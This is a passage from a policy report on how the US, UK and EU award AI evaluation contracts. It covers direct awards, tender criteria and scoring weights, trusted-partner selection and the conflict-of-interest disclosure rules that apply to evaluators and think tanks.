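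Liu named four candidates: a MITRE centre for national security engineering, an Institute for Defense Analyses centre for communications and computing, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. All four have security-cleared staff and secure facilities. Liu thought NIST's own testing centre was too small to do the work within 30 days, and that the security agencies were unlikely to give the work to a public-facing body.

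The memo's cost estimates are $30–75 million for the first year and $20–50 million a year after that, figures the federation also gives in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). This would pay for 15 to 30 evaluations a year at first. If costs rise with the number of tests, each test would cost about $1.3–1.7 million after the first year.

The work would take 38 to 58 staff-years annually: 20 to 30 for testing, 12 to 18 for building secure systems and 6 to 10 for writing reports. That is less than 1% of the 6,053 staff-years that Congress lets the Defense Department buy from its FFRDCs. Liu called the staffing figures "very general and hypothetical" and said a firm budget would need a formal estimate from the department and the centres.

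For comparison, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated in May 2026 that CAISI could monitor the AI landscape and run evaluations for $13.7 million. This much lower figure excludes computing, contracting and other staff, which IFP counted separately within a total of up to $84 million for all the centre's tasks. Unclassified tests at NIST also would not replace the classified ones.

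It's also unclear how ready the existing centres are. The federation's proposal for a Commerce Department laboratory found that the Software Engineering Institute's AI work focused on defence and did not provide the comprehensive evaluation of frontier models that NIST needed. Liu's plan requires less, mainly tests of cyber capabilities, so both assessments could be right. The institute would still need people who know how to get a frontier model to perform at its best.

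Liu's main argument for FFRDCs was that they "hold no stake" in whether the NSA puts a model on its list. She argued that developers do not control FFRDCs' income because sponsoring agreements restrict outside work. She also made the stronger claim that FFRDCs cannot take money from the companies whose models they might assess.

The FAR, however, leaves each sponsoring agreement to determine whether an FFRDC may accept outside work, and from whom. The older text lists profit-making organisations among the possible clients. The overhauled version omits them, but its list only gives examples, so it does not rule them out. Before relying on Liu's claim, the Defense Department would have to check the four agreements and add a ban on developers' money to any that lacked one.

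A bigger gap is that an FFRDC's rules do not cover its parent organisation. A ban on outside work at Lincoln Laboratory would not stop an MIT department from taking a developer's research money. Carnegie Mellon University also does AI measurement work outside its FFRDC. It announced in September 2024 that NIST had given it $6 million for a joint research centre. That money is public and creates no tie to a developer, but the centre shows how much relevant work a parent can do outside the FFRDC's rules.

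An FFRDC does have a stake in pleasing its sponsor. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would pay for and oversee the tests. Researchers who found that a classified benchmark was badly designed would have to tell the organisation that helped write it. They would also have some interest in keeping a programme worth tens of millions of dollars a year, though this gives them no obvious reason to favour one developer over another.

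Liu conceded that FFRDCs "are not perfectly insulated" and that federal auditors had criticised their oversight and lack of competition. Her proposal would still improve on the order as written, because the NSA would have to explain any decision to overrule a written technical report. It also compares well with current practice outside government, where developers produce their own evaluations or choose who does them. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) criticises that practice. But the plan would mostly replace dependence on developers with dependence on the Defense Department. A second reviewer from outside the department, perhaps a cleared team from CAISI, would make the results more credible.

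### NIST's $20 million award to MITRE

On 22 December 2025 NIST announced a $20 million award to MITRE to run two AI centres, one to raise productivity in manufacturing and the other to protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. The centres would develop and promote AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and the technology evaluations needed to support them.

NIST used the words "award" and "agreement" and described the deal as an expansion of its collaboration with MITRE, but did not name the legal instrument or mention a competition. Neither did MITRE (2025), which presented the centres as building on its work at NIST's cybersecurity FFRDC. CyberScoop's *NIST, MITRE announce $20 million research effort on AI cybersecurity* quotes a MITRE manager in response to a reporter's request to NIST for more details. The manager said the organisation was bringing "all of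 MITRE to bear" and hoped for major results within three years.

NIST may have used a task order under the FFRDC contract. That would have let it act quickly and without a new competition, and MITRE would have had to meet the FFRDC rules on conflicts. The infrastructure centre fits a cybersecurity FFRDC well, but the manufacturing centre fits less easily unless NIST counts it under MITRE's special competence.

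A cooperative agreement is also plausible, because NIST and MITRE staff were to work together and American industry was to benefit. The grant rules would then apply, and the FFRDC's ban on organisational conflicts would not automatically cover the work. MITRE planned to work with "industry partners". If one of them sold the AI agents that the centres evaluated, MITRE would have to manage a conflict of interest, and the type of agreement would determine which rules it had to follow.

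It is also unclear whether anyone else could compete. In the same announcement, NIST described a larger project, an institute for AI in manufacturing with up to $70 million of federal money over five years. According to King & Spalding's *NIST Establishes AI Centers to Advance U.S. Manufacturing Productivity* (2026), NIST had published a call for applications for the institute in July 2024 and planned to choose among the applicants. So NIST was able to run an open competition for AI research. It may have had a good reason to go straight to MITRE, which already had a laboratory, relevant tools and a working relationship with the agency. The announcement could have resolved the uncertainty by naming the legal instrument and the reason for choosing MITRE.

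### The UK's £720,000 award to Mila

The British government published far more about a much smaller award. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of research on the risks of advanced AI, and UK AISI provides its secretariat. For the 2025/2026 edition, UK AISI needed an organisation to recruit, employ and pay the writers, designers and proofreaders. It chose Mila, the Montreal AI institute that Bengio led, which had worked on the previous editions.

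The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which houses UK AISI, announced the planned contract on 23 April 2025 in a notice titled *International Resource*. The notice gave the price, the dates, the legal grounds and several paragraphs of reasons. A second notice with the same title, dated 19 May 2025, recorded the decision and a pause of eight working days before anyone could sign. Potential rivals therefore had more than a month from the first notice to object.

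The department's main reason for choosing Mila was Bengio, whom a minister had appointed directly and whose term had been extended by a year. The writers had to answer to him, and the department argued that hiring them through his own institute created a direct link that no other organisation could provide. It also said that Mila was a leader in AI safety research, with the largest concentration of academic deep learning researchers.

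The argument about accountability is weaker than it looks, because a university or a research charity could have employed the writers under a contract that put Bengio in charge of their work. Mila's concentration of researchers is a better reason to think it could recruit good writers, but it doesn't show that no other organisation could. The department also created part of the problem itself by treating the chair's institute as the only possible supplier after a minister had picked the chair without a competition.

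The department cited two legal grounds. One applies when, for technical reasons, only one supplier can do the work and there is no reasonable alternative. The other covers repeat work when a new supplier's services would be incompatible with the existing ones, causing disproportionate technical difficulties. The notice does not explain what the technical difficulty would be, though changing the organisation that pays a report's authors would be inconvenient, especially with a deadline in early 2026.

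The most convincing practical reason for the award is continuity. Mila had already helped deliver two editions, the contract was for less than a year, and a competition might have delayed a report that governments were expecting. A reasonable official could have made the same decision. The department would have justified the award better if its notices had relied on those facts and stated whether it had approached anyone else.

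The notices also contain little about conflicts of interest. The April notice has only "Yes" beside the entry for a conflicts assessment. UK procurement law requires the department to prepare one but not to publish it, and the law's definition of a conflict mainly covers ministers and people acting for the buyer. The department could therefore answer "Yes" without having examined Mila's income from AI companies. It also had a more obvious tie to explain, because Bengio was to choose the writers and his institute was to receive the money to pay them. Nothing in the notices suggests that he gained personally, but an outsider could reasonably ask whether he did.

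### When a direct award is defensible

A direct award is easiest to defend when only one organisation can do the work. For example, only one evaluator may have a test that the government needs this month, or have both security-cleared staff and a suitable laboratory. Familiarity with the partner is a poor reason, because it will nearly always favour the organisation that won last time.

US rules allow direct contracts on several grounds, including a single capable supplier, unusual urgency and national security. The most useful ground for AI lets an agency choose a university, nonprofit or FFRDC to "establish or maintain an essential engineering, research, or development capability". Almost any good AI evaluator could fit that description, so the scope of this ground depends heavily on how strictly "essential" is interpreted. Officials may not justify a direct contract by citing poor planning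 or concerns about how much money is available. An urgent contract above the small-purchase limit normally cannot last more than a year.

An agency can hold a competition for frontier research even when the work is too uncertain to specify in advance. It can publish a broad agency announcement, which describes the problems to be studied and lets researchers propose the methods. Scientific reviewers then judge each proposal on its merits. Under the FAR, this counts as full competition. The EU AI Office also used a tender to get outside help with testing.

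The FAR requires a written justification for most direct contracts. It must describe the need, the legal ground, the partner's unique qualifications and what officials did to find other suppliers. It must also list any organisation that wrote to express interest, and any steps the agency may take to make competition possible next time. The contracting officer can approve awards of up to $900,000. The agency's advocate for competition must approve awards above that, and a more senior official must approve those above $20 million. The agency then publishes the justification, with trade secrets removed, for at least 30 days, unless publication would create a security risk.

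This is a good template for grants, CRADAs and unpaid partnerships too, even where the law does not require it. Officials should write and date the description of the need before they choose a partner. They can also publish a short notice of their plans and invite other organisations to show that they could do the work. The agency may find a better partner this way. If no suitable organisation replies, that is much better evidence that there was only one candidate than the agency's own assurance.

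The FAR's list of required contents does not include conflicts of interest. For an AI research partner, the file should also record which developers and major donors the partner depends on, who in the agency reviewed those ties, and why they decided the work could go ahead.

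## Setting the criteria and running the competition

An official who holds a competition has to tell bidders in advance what the agency needs and how it will choose between them. If the criteria are vague, scorers can rely on reputation instead, which favours the organisations they already know.

### Turning a research need into criteria

Suppose a government wants to know whether a new model would help someone make a biological weapon. The agency running the competition could ask bidders to name the people who would do the work, and require at least one with laboratory experience of dangerous pathogens and one who has tested frontier models. It could then score the evidence of each person's expertise, such as earlier studies. A broader criterion like "expertise in AI and biology" wouldn't help the agency choose, because every bidder would claim it. Asking for names also makes it harder for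 a bidder to win because of a famous researcher who won't work on the project.

To compare methods, the agency can set every bidder the same exercise, such as designing a test of one laboratory skill. Scorers would look at whether the design compares the model with human experts, and how hard the testers would try to get the model's best performance. They should agree beforehand what kind of answer earns half marks, because otherwise the scores of strict and generous scorers won't be comparable.

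Security works better as a pass-or-fail condition than as a scored criterion, because a clever method or a low price does not make up for failing to protect the test questions and results. The same goes for the most serious conflicts of interest. If independence only earned points, an evaluator that also worked for the developer under test could win by cutting its price.

A low price may reflect outside support rather than efficiency. A nonprofit with a large grant can charge less than its work costs, and so can an evaluator that gets free use of a developer's models. The agency can ask bidders for the full cost of the work and the source of any money the contract would not provide.

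### The EU AI Office's 2025 tender

The EU AI Office held a competition for this kind of help in 2025, under the reference EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0032. According to the European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the office wanted contractors to help it monitor compliance with the AI Act and assess the risks of general-purpose models. It split the work into six separate contracts, called lots, so a specialist could bid for one subject without covering the rest.

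The planned values of the lots add up to €9.08 million, the same total that the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gave when it announced the coming tender in spring 2025. The estimate had risen to €9.33 million by July, according to a copy of the notice on licitatia.ro, a Romanian tender database (*Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025).

Two groups of winners have announced their contracts, one in FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) and the other in an announcement from the consultancy Technopolis Group. The lead contractor for Lot 4 and the winners of Lots 2, 3 and 6 do not appear to have announced theirs.

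| Lot | Subject | Planned value | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks | €1.8 million | Consortium led by FAR.AI |
| 2 | Cyberattacks | €2 million | Unclear |
| 3 | Loss of human control over AI | €1.8 million | Unclear |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation of people | €1.2 million | Lead unclear; FAR.AI is a subcontractor |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.2 million | Technopolis Group and collaborators |
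| 6 | Software for testing AI agents | €1.08 million | Unclear |

The first five lots involve similar tasks. Each contractor holds workshops with the AI Office to work out how a harm could occur and what level of risk should cause concern. It then builds new tests, fits existing public ones into the same framework and writes a standard procedure for assessing models. The office can also order uplift studies and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. Between these jobs, the contractor briefs the office on new models and incidents.

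The new tests are to be private to the Commission. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass, so a contractor's security and its other clients matter a good deal. A leak could make even well-designed tests worthless.

FAR.AI is a nonprofit that researches AI safety. Its consortium for Lot 1 includes SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on AI governance and risk modelling. Three subcontractors provide threat modelling (GovAI, a think tank), knowledge of CBRN threats (Nemesys Insights) and test building (Equistamp). Few single organisations could cover all of that, but dividing the work leaves each with a small share of the money. If the contract is worth its planned value, the six organisations share about €600,000 a year for three years. That averages €100,000 each a year, roughly the cost of one specialist.

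For Lot 5, Technopolis Group is working with the Dutch research organisation TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. The project runs until the end of 2028. Technopolis had already helped the AI Office prepare its code of practice for general-purpose models. That experience is relevant, and it probably also gave the firm a better idea of what the office wanted than a newcomer would have.

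### How the Commission writes its criteria

The notice for the AI safety tender describes the tasks but not the criteria, which the Commission normally puts in separate tender specifications. *Design, Development and Deployment of Public-Facing Multilingual Chatbots*, another tender from the same directorate-general, shows how it writes criteria. That contract is for building chatbots that explain the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The AI safety tender may have used different numbers and conditions.

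The Commission used three sets of criteria for the chatbots:

- **Exclusion criteria** rule out bidders on legal grounds such as fraud or bankruptcy. All bidders sign a declaration, but the Commission normally asks only the likely winner for proof.
- **Selection criteria** set a minimum level of ability. A bidder needed an average yearly turnover above €100,000 and two similar projects in the past three years, each worth at least €50,000. It could count the experience of its partners and subcontractors.
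- **Award criteria** rank the bids that remain. Price counted for 40% and quality for 60%. The technical approach was worth up to 50 quality points, with a minimum of 25.

Because the Commission checks bidders' ability separately from ranking their proposals, a large consultancy cannot outscore a small evaluator just by listing more past projects. Once both have met the minimum, the Commission compares what they propose to do. In a new field, however, the minimum itself can exclude well-qualified bidders. FAR.AI was founded in 2022, so a rule requiring ten years of experience in testing AI would have disqualified it and left the contract to older firms with less relevant knowledge.

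The Commission dealt with independence at the selection stage. It required a declaration from each bidder, from its declared subcontractors and from the individual experts on the team. It presumed a conflict if anyone involved in the work had advised, represented or been employed by a very large online platform or search engine in the previous three years. Such a bidder could still win, but only if it proposed adequate measures to address the conflict. Otherwise, the Commission could treat the bidder as lacking the professional capacity to do the job.

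For a contract to test models, the natural equivalent would be a tie to an AI developer. A three-year presumption would apply to many of the best candidates, because so many specialists have worked for developers. It would also miss some important ties, because the chatbot presumption covers jobs, advice and board seats but not a donation from someone who owns shares in the company.

The AI Office has been working on related rules for the external evaluators that developers use to show that they comply with the AI Act. It invited experts to a workshop on how independent and qualified those evaluators should be. The European Commission said the workshop was not meant to cover the requirements for its own scientific panel. An evaluator could therefore count as independent under one set of rules but not the other, which would be awkward because the same organisations do both kinds of work.

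### How the weights decide the winner

An invented competition with a price ceiling of €1.8 million shows how much depends on the weights. Bidder A has the best proposal and the highest price, C is the cheapest and weakest, and B is in between. The agency uses a common formula:

Score = quality weight × quality + price weight × 100 × lowest price ÷ bidder's price

With quality weighted at 70% and price at 30%, A gets 0.7 × 90 = 63 points for quality and 0.3 × 100 × 1.2 ÷ 1.7 = 21.2 points for price, for a total of 84.2.

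| Bidder | Quality | Price | Score at 70/30 | Score at 60/40 | Score at 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | €1.7 million | **84.2** | 82.2 | 80.3 |
| B | 84 | €1.5 million | 82.8 | **82.4** | 82.0 |
| C | 70 | €1.2 million | 79.0 | 82.0 | **85.0** |

Each set of weights produces a different winner from the same three bids. At 60/40, the split the Commission used for its chatbots, only 0.4 points separate first place from last. One more quality point for A or C would put that bid ahead of B, and two honest scorers could easily differ by more than one point.

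Percentages make it hard to see what the agency is agreeing to pay, so it helps to convert them back into money. A costs €200,000 more than B and scores six quality points higher, so the official can ask whether six points are worth €200,000. They probably are if they represent a virologist who would spot errors that B's team would miss, but not if A merely wrote a more polished project plan. An official can run invented bids like these through the formula before publishing the weights, and change the weights if the wrong sort of bidder keeps winning. Once the real bids arrive it is too late, because any change will look like a favour to someone.

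A minimum quality mark protects the agency from a cheap but poor bid, though it can also change which of the remaining bidders wins. At 65/35, A beats B by 83.2 to 82.6. If the agency requires at least 75 for quality, C is excluded and B becomes the cheapest remaining bidder. B then gets full marks for price and beats A by 89.6 to 89.4, even though neither has changed its offer and C would have lost anyway. The agency can avoid this by scoring each price against a fixed sum, such as the €1.8 million ceiling, instead of against the lowest bid.

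### Two British contracts

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) bought two pieces of AI research for UK AISI in 2025 and handled them very differently.

The smaller contract was for a review of the institute's own methods for assessing risk. DSIT awarded it to SaferAI, in Paris, for £63,542.92 after receiving one bid. In the award notice, *Justification* (2025), DSIT gave its legal ground as "absence of competition for technical reasons" and repeated this almost word for word in the space for an explanation. The notice listed weights of 100 for technical quality and 100 for price, but with only one bidder, no weights could have changed the result.

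DSIT published the notice on 2 October, the day it concluded the contract, so any rival that learned of the work from the notice was too late to offer to do it. DSIT also named itself as the body that would review complaints. A few months earlier, for the *International AI Safety Report*, it had given notice of its plan and several paragraphs of reasons.

There is a decent case for choosing SaferAI. It specialises in modelling risk, and the EU AI Office later picked a consortium that includes it. A full competition for a £64,000 contract could also have cost DSIT and the bidders a large part of what the work was worth. But DSIT could have emailed the brief to three or four organisations and asked each for two pages, which would have taken a week or two.

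Competition was particularly valuable here because the institute was the subject of the review. A reviewer that hopes for more work from the institute has some reason to go easy on its methods. An open competition would make it harder to suspect the department of picking a friendly reviewer, though the incentive would remain.

The larger contract, for research and tests on models' cyber and autonomous capabilities, received 18 bids, 13 of them from small and medium-sized organisations. According to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), quality counted for 70%, price for 20% and social value (wider benefits to the public, such as training or local jobs) for 10%. Rethink Priorities UK, a research nonprofit, won the £5 million contract.

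DSIT formally recorded this contract, too, as an award without a published call for competition, because it used a dynamic purchasing system, a list of approved suppliers that stays open to new members and from which departments invite bids. Counting direct awards by that label alone would therefore give the wrong total. The department had first estimated the contract at £2.5 million and did not explain why the final figure was double that. If suppliers saw only the lower estimate, some that did not bid might have done so for the larger sum.

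### Trusted partners under Executive Order 14409

The US government is choosing one group of AI partners without published criteria. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for "trusted partners" that can use the most capable models after the government gets early access but before general release. Developers and the government are to select these partners together, to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. The order does not define a trusted partner or list any qualifications, and the administration has not released the framework that might do so.

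Trusted partners benefit from early access to models, even if they do no research for the government and receive no money from it. A security company that gets a powerful model weeks ahead of its rivals can find flaws in its customers' systems sooner, and may win new customers as a result.

Secrecy has advantages. Every additional user makes a model more likely to leak, as Mingyan (Iris) Liu acknowledged in the Federation of American Scientists memo on the order. Detailed criteria could help a hostile government guess which organisations hold an unreleased model and what their defences are. A written list of qualifications might also prevent officials from bringing in a partner overnight. They may need to do so if, for example, a model finds a flaw in software that only one company can repair.

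Liu argued that the lack of criteria would let the choice depend on existing relationships with government or industry, and would leave smaller infrastructure firms behind. The order gives some reason to worry about this. It tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including the most capable models where appropriate, but these organisations are among the least likely to know anyone at a developer or at the National Security Agency. They may also be the least able to keep an unreleased model secure. Officials and developers have to decide how much risk of a leak to accept in order to protect a small hospital, and without published criteria outsiders cannot tell how they made that choice.

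Liu proposed that NIST, in consultation with the security agencies, publish criteria based on what a partner does, after public comment. An organisation might qualify, for instance, because it runs an essential service or maintains widely used software, and can store the model securely. This seems right. The danger of leaks is a good reason to limit the number of partners, and perhaps to keep their names and exact defences secret, but a much weaker reason to hide the general qualifications, which would tell an attacker little it could not guess.

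### The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative

Liu's main precedent was the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) set up in August 2021 and uses to share threat information with companies. Its first members were mostly the biggest cloud and security companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and CrowdStrike.

By May 2024, CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) had 321 partner organisations, but how to join was still unclear. The Record's *CISA advisors urge changes to JCDC's goals, operations, membership criteria* reported that CISA's outside advisers voted to recommend changes after some members complained. The CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee's *Optimizing CISA’s Cyber Operational Collaboration Platform* (2024) asked the agency to develop, within 60 days, clear criteria for taking part, so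 that would-be members would know how to join and existing ones would know how to stay.

CISA's director, Jen Easterly, agreed four months later. But in her *Formal Response to Recommendations Provided on June 5, 2024* (Easterly, 2024), she listed the completion date as "TBD" and promised to finish within 60 days of accepting the recommendation. The agency was still studying how it selected members. According to Liu, it never published clear criteria.

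Liu's conclusion that undefined criteria had "proven to be ineffective" goes further than the evidence. The advisers consistently heard that the collaborative was valuable, and they praised its work after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and during the emergency over Log4j, a serious flaw in widely used software. So a partnership can respond well to a crisis without published criteria. The collaborative's growth to 321 members also suggests that it was not closed to newcomers, although it may have admitted them later than it should have.

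The collaborative could add a member and send it the same warnings as everyone else at little extra risk. Giving 321 organisations early access to an AI model would be far more dangerous, so there will be fewer places for trusted partners, and each will be worth more. The lack of criteria is therefore a more serious problem for trusted partners than it was for the collaborative.

### When only a few organisations can do the work

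Even well-written criteria cannot produce real competition if only one or two organisations can meet them. The same organisations appear repeatedly in government AI testing. SaferAI won the British review in October 2025 and was part of the winning EU consortium four months later. FAR.AI is working on two of the six EU lots. SecureBio (2026) described its part in Lot 1 as its second major government contract for biological tests, after one from CAISI.

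The £5 million British contract attracted 18 bids, which means the field of bidders is not always tiny. That contract was large and covered a broad subject, and many organisations can do some kind of AI testing. A narrow need, such as a test of advanced virology skills, will attract far fewer bids, so officials should check the market for each need.

Consortia both ease and worsen the problem. They let small specialists take on work that none could manage alone, as in Lot 1, but they can also reduce the number of bids, since six organisations that join one bid might otherwise have formed two competing teams. The Commission's chatbot rules partly addressed this by allowing a subcontractor to work with several bidders as long as those bidders prepared their bids independently. A team that signed a rare expert first therefore could not keep that expert out of rival bids unless it insisted on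 exclusivity.

The time allowed for bidding also affects who can compete. The AI Office published its tender on 10 July 2025 with bids due by 25 August, which gave organisations about six and a half weeks during the European summer holidays. That is easier for a consultancy with a bid-writing team than for a nonprofit that has never sold anything to the Commission and has to learn the rules, find partners and write the proposal at the same time. The announcement in spring gave some warning, but a later deadline would have helped.

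The agency also needs people to judge the bids, and in a small field the best reviewers often work with the bidders, or hope to. The agency can look for scientists in neighbouring subjects. A virologist who has never tested an AI model can still say whether a proposed laboratory exercise makes sense, and a statistician can judge whether a study has enough participants.

Winning one contract makes it easier to win the next. The contractor learns what officials want and builds tests that nobody else has seen. The client may also be able to hire it again without a competition. In the chatbot contract, the Commission kept the right to buy similar services from the winner within three years, worth up to half the original contract. An agency can reduce this advantage by owning the tests and their documentation, so that a new contractor could take them over.

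Relying on the same specialists creates another risk for governments. SecureBio plans to fit its existing Virology Capabilities Test into the Commission's framework, and it has also developed biological tests for the American centre. If its tests for both overlook the same danger, each government could take the other's result as confirmation. Paying a second organisation to design a small part of the tests from scratch would cost more than using one supplier, but it would give officials a way to notice such a mistake.

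## What a partner must declare about its funding and ties

The law rarely requires a think tank or evaluator to tell officials about all its funders. Federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) have the broadest duty, because they must disclose their affairs to the agency that sponsors them. Other partners are subject to various rules, most of which lawmakers wrote to prevent favouritism in government purchasing or to expose lobbying and foreign influence, so they often don't cover a donation from someone who owns part of an AI company.

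These are the main rules in force in early December 2026:

| Rule | Who declares | What | Threshold | To whom | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US contracts: FAR subpart 9.5 | Bidders, if the contracting officer asks | Ties that could bias the work or give an unfair advantage | None stated | Contracting officer | No general duty to publish |
| US contracts: FAR part 3 | Contractors' staff who help an agency buy things | Personal financial interests | Contracts above $350,000 | Their employer | No |
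| US grants: 2 CFR 200.112 | Recipients and subrecipients | Potential conflicts, as the agency's policy defines them | Set by each agency | The agency, or the body passing on its money | No general duty to publish |
| House "Truth in Testimony" rule | Witnesses from outside government | Federal and foreign government money related to the hearing; positions in interested organisations | None | The committee | Yes |
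| Foreign Agents Registration Act | Agents of foreign governments, companies or people | Agreements, activities, income and spending | None | Justice Department | Yes |
| US nonprofit tax return (Form 990, Schedule B) | Most nonprofits | Larger donors and amounts | $5,000, or 2% of contributions for many charities if that is higher | Internal Revenue Service | Amounts, but usually not names |
| EU Financial Regulation | Bidders | Grounds for exclusion and conflicting professional interests | None in general | The EU body that is buying | No general duty to publish |
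| EU Transparency Register | Registered organisations, including think tanks | Budget, funding sources and largest contributors | Contributors above both €10,000 and 10% of the budget | The register | Yes |
| EU AI Act, scientific panel | Each expert | Personal and professional interests | None in the Act | AI Office | Yes |
| UK Procurement Act 2023 | The department that is buying | Conflicts of ministers and people acting for the department | Contracts above about £135,000 for central government services | The department's own file | Only that an assessment exists |

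### US contracts

Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 9.5* (2026), the contracting officer has to look for conflicts of interest when awarding a federal contract, starting with the government's own files and readily available sources such as trade journals and business directories. Bidders do not fill in a standard form about their conflicts. Officers should avoid "burdensome information requirements", and need to record their judgement formally only when they find a substantive issue.

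An officer who sees a significant potential conflict must write an analysis and have a superior approve it. The call for bids must then describe the conflict and any limits on the winner's later work. The officer can ask bidders for information at this stage, but only after suspecting a conflict. A business directory is unlikely to show, for example, that the main donor behind an evaluator's largest grant invested early in Anthropic.

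The subpart covers nonprofits as well as companies, but its examples come from older kinds of government work, such as submarine engines and rocket fuel. Its rule on evaluation services covers contractors that judge offers for government business, so it does not apply to an evaluator that tests a model the agency has no plans to buy. The officer can still act, because conflicts under the subpart are not limited to the situations it describes.

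Part 3 of the FAR has a separate rule for contractor employees whose work is close to the government's own buying decisions, such as helping to judge bids. The contractor must collect a disclosure of interests from each of these employees and keep them off tasks where it cannot prevent a conflict, according to the law firm Schwabe's *FAR Council Finalizes Revisions to Parts 3, 17, 27, and 45* (2025). The agency may never see the disclosures because they go to the contractor.

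The rules attached to the Department of War's *Class Deviation* (2026) also require bidders to disclose whether a foreign government owns or controls them if the contract needs access to top secret or similarly protected information. (The Defense Department now also uses the name Department of War.) Control means the power to choose the bidder's officers or most of its board, so a foreign government could be a think tank's largest donor without counting as controlling it.

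The conflict rules stayed in subpart 9.5 when the FAR Council rewrote Part 9 in 2025. Schwabe's *Part 9* (2025), which compares the old and new texts, shows mainly small procedural changes, such as "must" in place of "shall". Defence contracting officers have used the new text since 17 February 2026. The council then published a formal proposal for Part 9 in September and took comments until 19 October, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*.

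### The unfinished rule on bidders' disclosures

Congress tried to put more of the burden on bidders. In December 2022 it passed the Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition Act, which gave the FAR Council 18 months, until June 2024, to update the rules. The council missed the deadline. It proposed a rule in January 2025, in the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025), but left it out of that year's overhaul of Part 3 and said it would deal with it separately.

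On 20 July 2026, four senators from both parties wrote to the White House's procurement office to ask when the rule would be ready (Peters, Grassley and colleagues, 2026). They had some reason to worry, because an earlier attempt to rewrite the conflict rules began in 2011 and the agencies withdrew it ten years later as out of date.

Under the 2025 proposal, an officer who thinks the work may create conflicts would add a standard provision to the call for bids. Each bidder would then have to:

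- disclose all relevant information about any organisational conflict of interest;
- describe its safeguards, and any professional standards that apply to it;
- state that, as far as it knows, it has left nothing relevant out;
- explain how it would deal with each conflict;
- update its answers if the facts change.

The winner would also have to report new conflicts promptly during the contract. Purchases of commercial products and purchases below a set limit, currently $350,000, would be exempt, so many small research contracts would not be covered.

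The proposal distinguishes three kinds of conflict. An evaluator has "impaired objectivity" if, for example, it earns fees from the developer whose model it tests. "Biased ground rules" arise when a contractor's work for the government lets it shape a later competition, for instance by writing the test specification that bidders must meet. "Unequal access to information" means a bidder has useful information from the government that its rivals lack.

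These definitions would help with AI research, but they leave a gap. The definition of biased ground rules covers only influence that a contractor gains while performing a government contract. RAND researchers contributed to President Biden's executive order on AI, which assigned NIST work that RAND was later reportedly in line to do. If they gave that help outside a contract, as think tanks often do, the definition would not cover it.

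The best part of the proposal lets the contracting officer list the types of client or industry relationship that might cause a problem, and officials can adopt it without waiting for the final rule. For a test of frontier models, the list could include developers, the cloud companies that invest in them, and donors with large shareholdings in either. If officials ask only for "any conflicts", each bidder has to decide whether a donor's shares count, and bidders with the most to declare have a reason to interpret the request narrowly.

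### US grants and unpaid agreements

The federal grant rule, 2 CFR 200.112, requires each agency to have a conflict of interest policy, and grant recipients must disclose potential conflicts in writing as that policy requires. What a think tank must disclose therefore depends on the agency. For example, a policy that covers only researchers who buy equipment from their relatives would not require a think tank to disclose its donors.

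In May 2026 the White House budget office proposed a new disclosure requirement, according to the law firm Venable's *The Administration’s Proposed Revisions to the Uniform Guidance Are Here* (2026). Applicants would have to disclose whether anyone who worked on the proposal, or would work on the project, had been employed by the awarding agency in the previous two years. Such employment would not disqualify the applicant.

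Asking applicants about former agency employees would reveal that an evaluator applying to NIST had hired someone from NIST, but not that it had hired someone from OpenAI. The question is worth asking because a former agency employee may know how the agency makes its decisions. For AI testing, though, a recent job at an AI developer matters at least as much.

The addition cannot take effect yet. A stopgap funding law signed on 2 September blocks the budget office from finishing its rewrite of the grant rules until 11 December, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026).

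No comparable rule covers cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) or unpaid voluntary agreements. The agency learns about a partner's funding only if it asks or if the agreement requires disclosure.

### Witnesses, foreign agents and tax returns

Several US rules apply to think tanks whether or not they work for an agency. These rules can help an official check what a partner declares about its funding and ties, but each has a narrow purpose.

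A witness from outside government before a House committee must list federal grants and contracts, and money from foreign governments, that relate to the subject of the hearing. The list goes back 36 months and covers the witness and any organisation the witness represents. The witness must also disclose any role as a director, officer or adviser of an organisation with an interest in the subject. The House publishes these disclosures.

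The House rule does not require witnesses to list company or foundation money, so a witness on AI could comply without mentioning a grant from an American developer. Some witnesses disclose such funding voluntarily. The Quincy Institute cites Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, who disclosed funding from three weapons makers when he testified about military drones. Quincy also found that many witnesses ignore the rule's disclosure requirement.

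The Foreign Agents Registration Act covers people and organisations that do political or publicity work in the United States at the request or under the direction of a foreign principal. They must register with the Justice Department and report what they do and what they are paid. A foreign donation alone does not make a think tank an agent, and the act exempts genuine academic and scientific work. The Quincy Institute wants the department to clarify what an unregistered think tank may do for its foreign donors. A more important limit for AI is that the act does not cover grants from OpenAI or Anthropic to American think tanks, because that money is not foreign.

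Most American nonprofits also file Form 990, an annual tax return. Its Schedule B lists larger donors, but the public copy normally omits their names. Private foundations, however, must publicly name their own donors and list the grants they make, so an official can sometimes find a gift to a partner in the foundation's filing.

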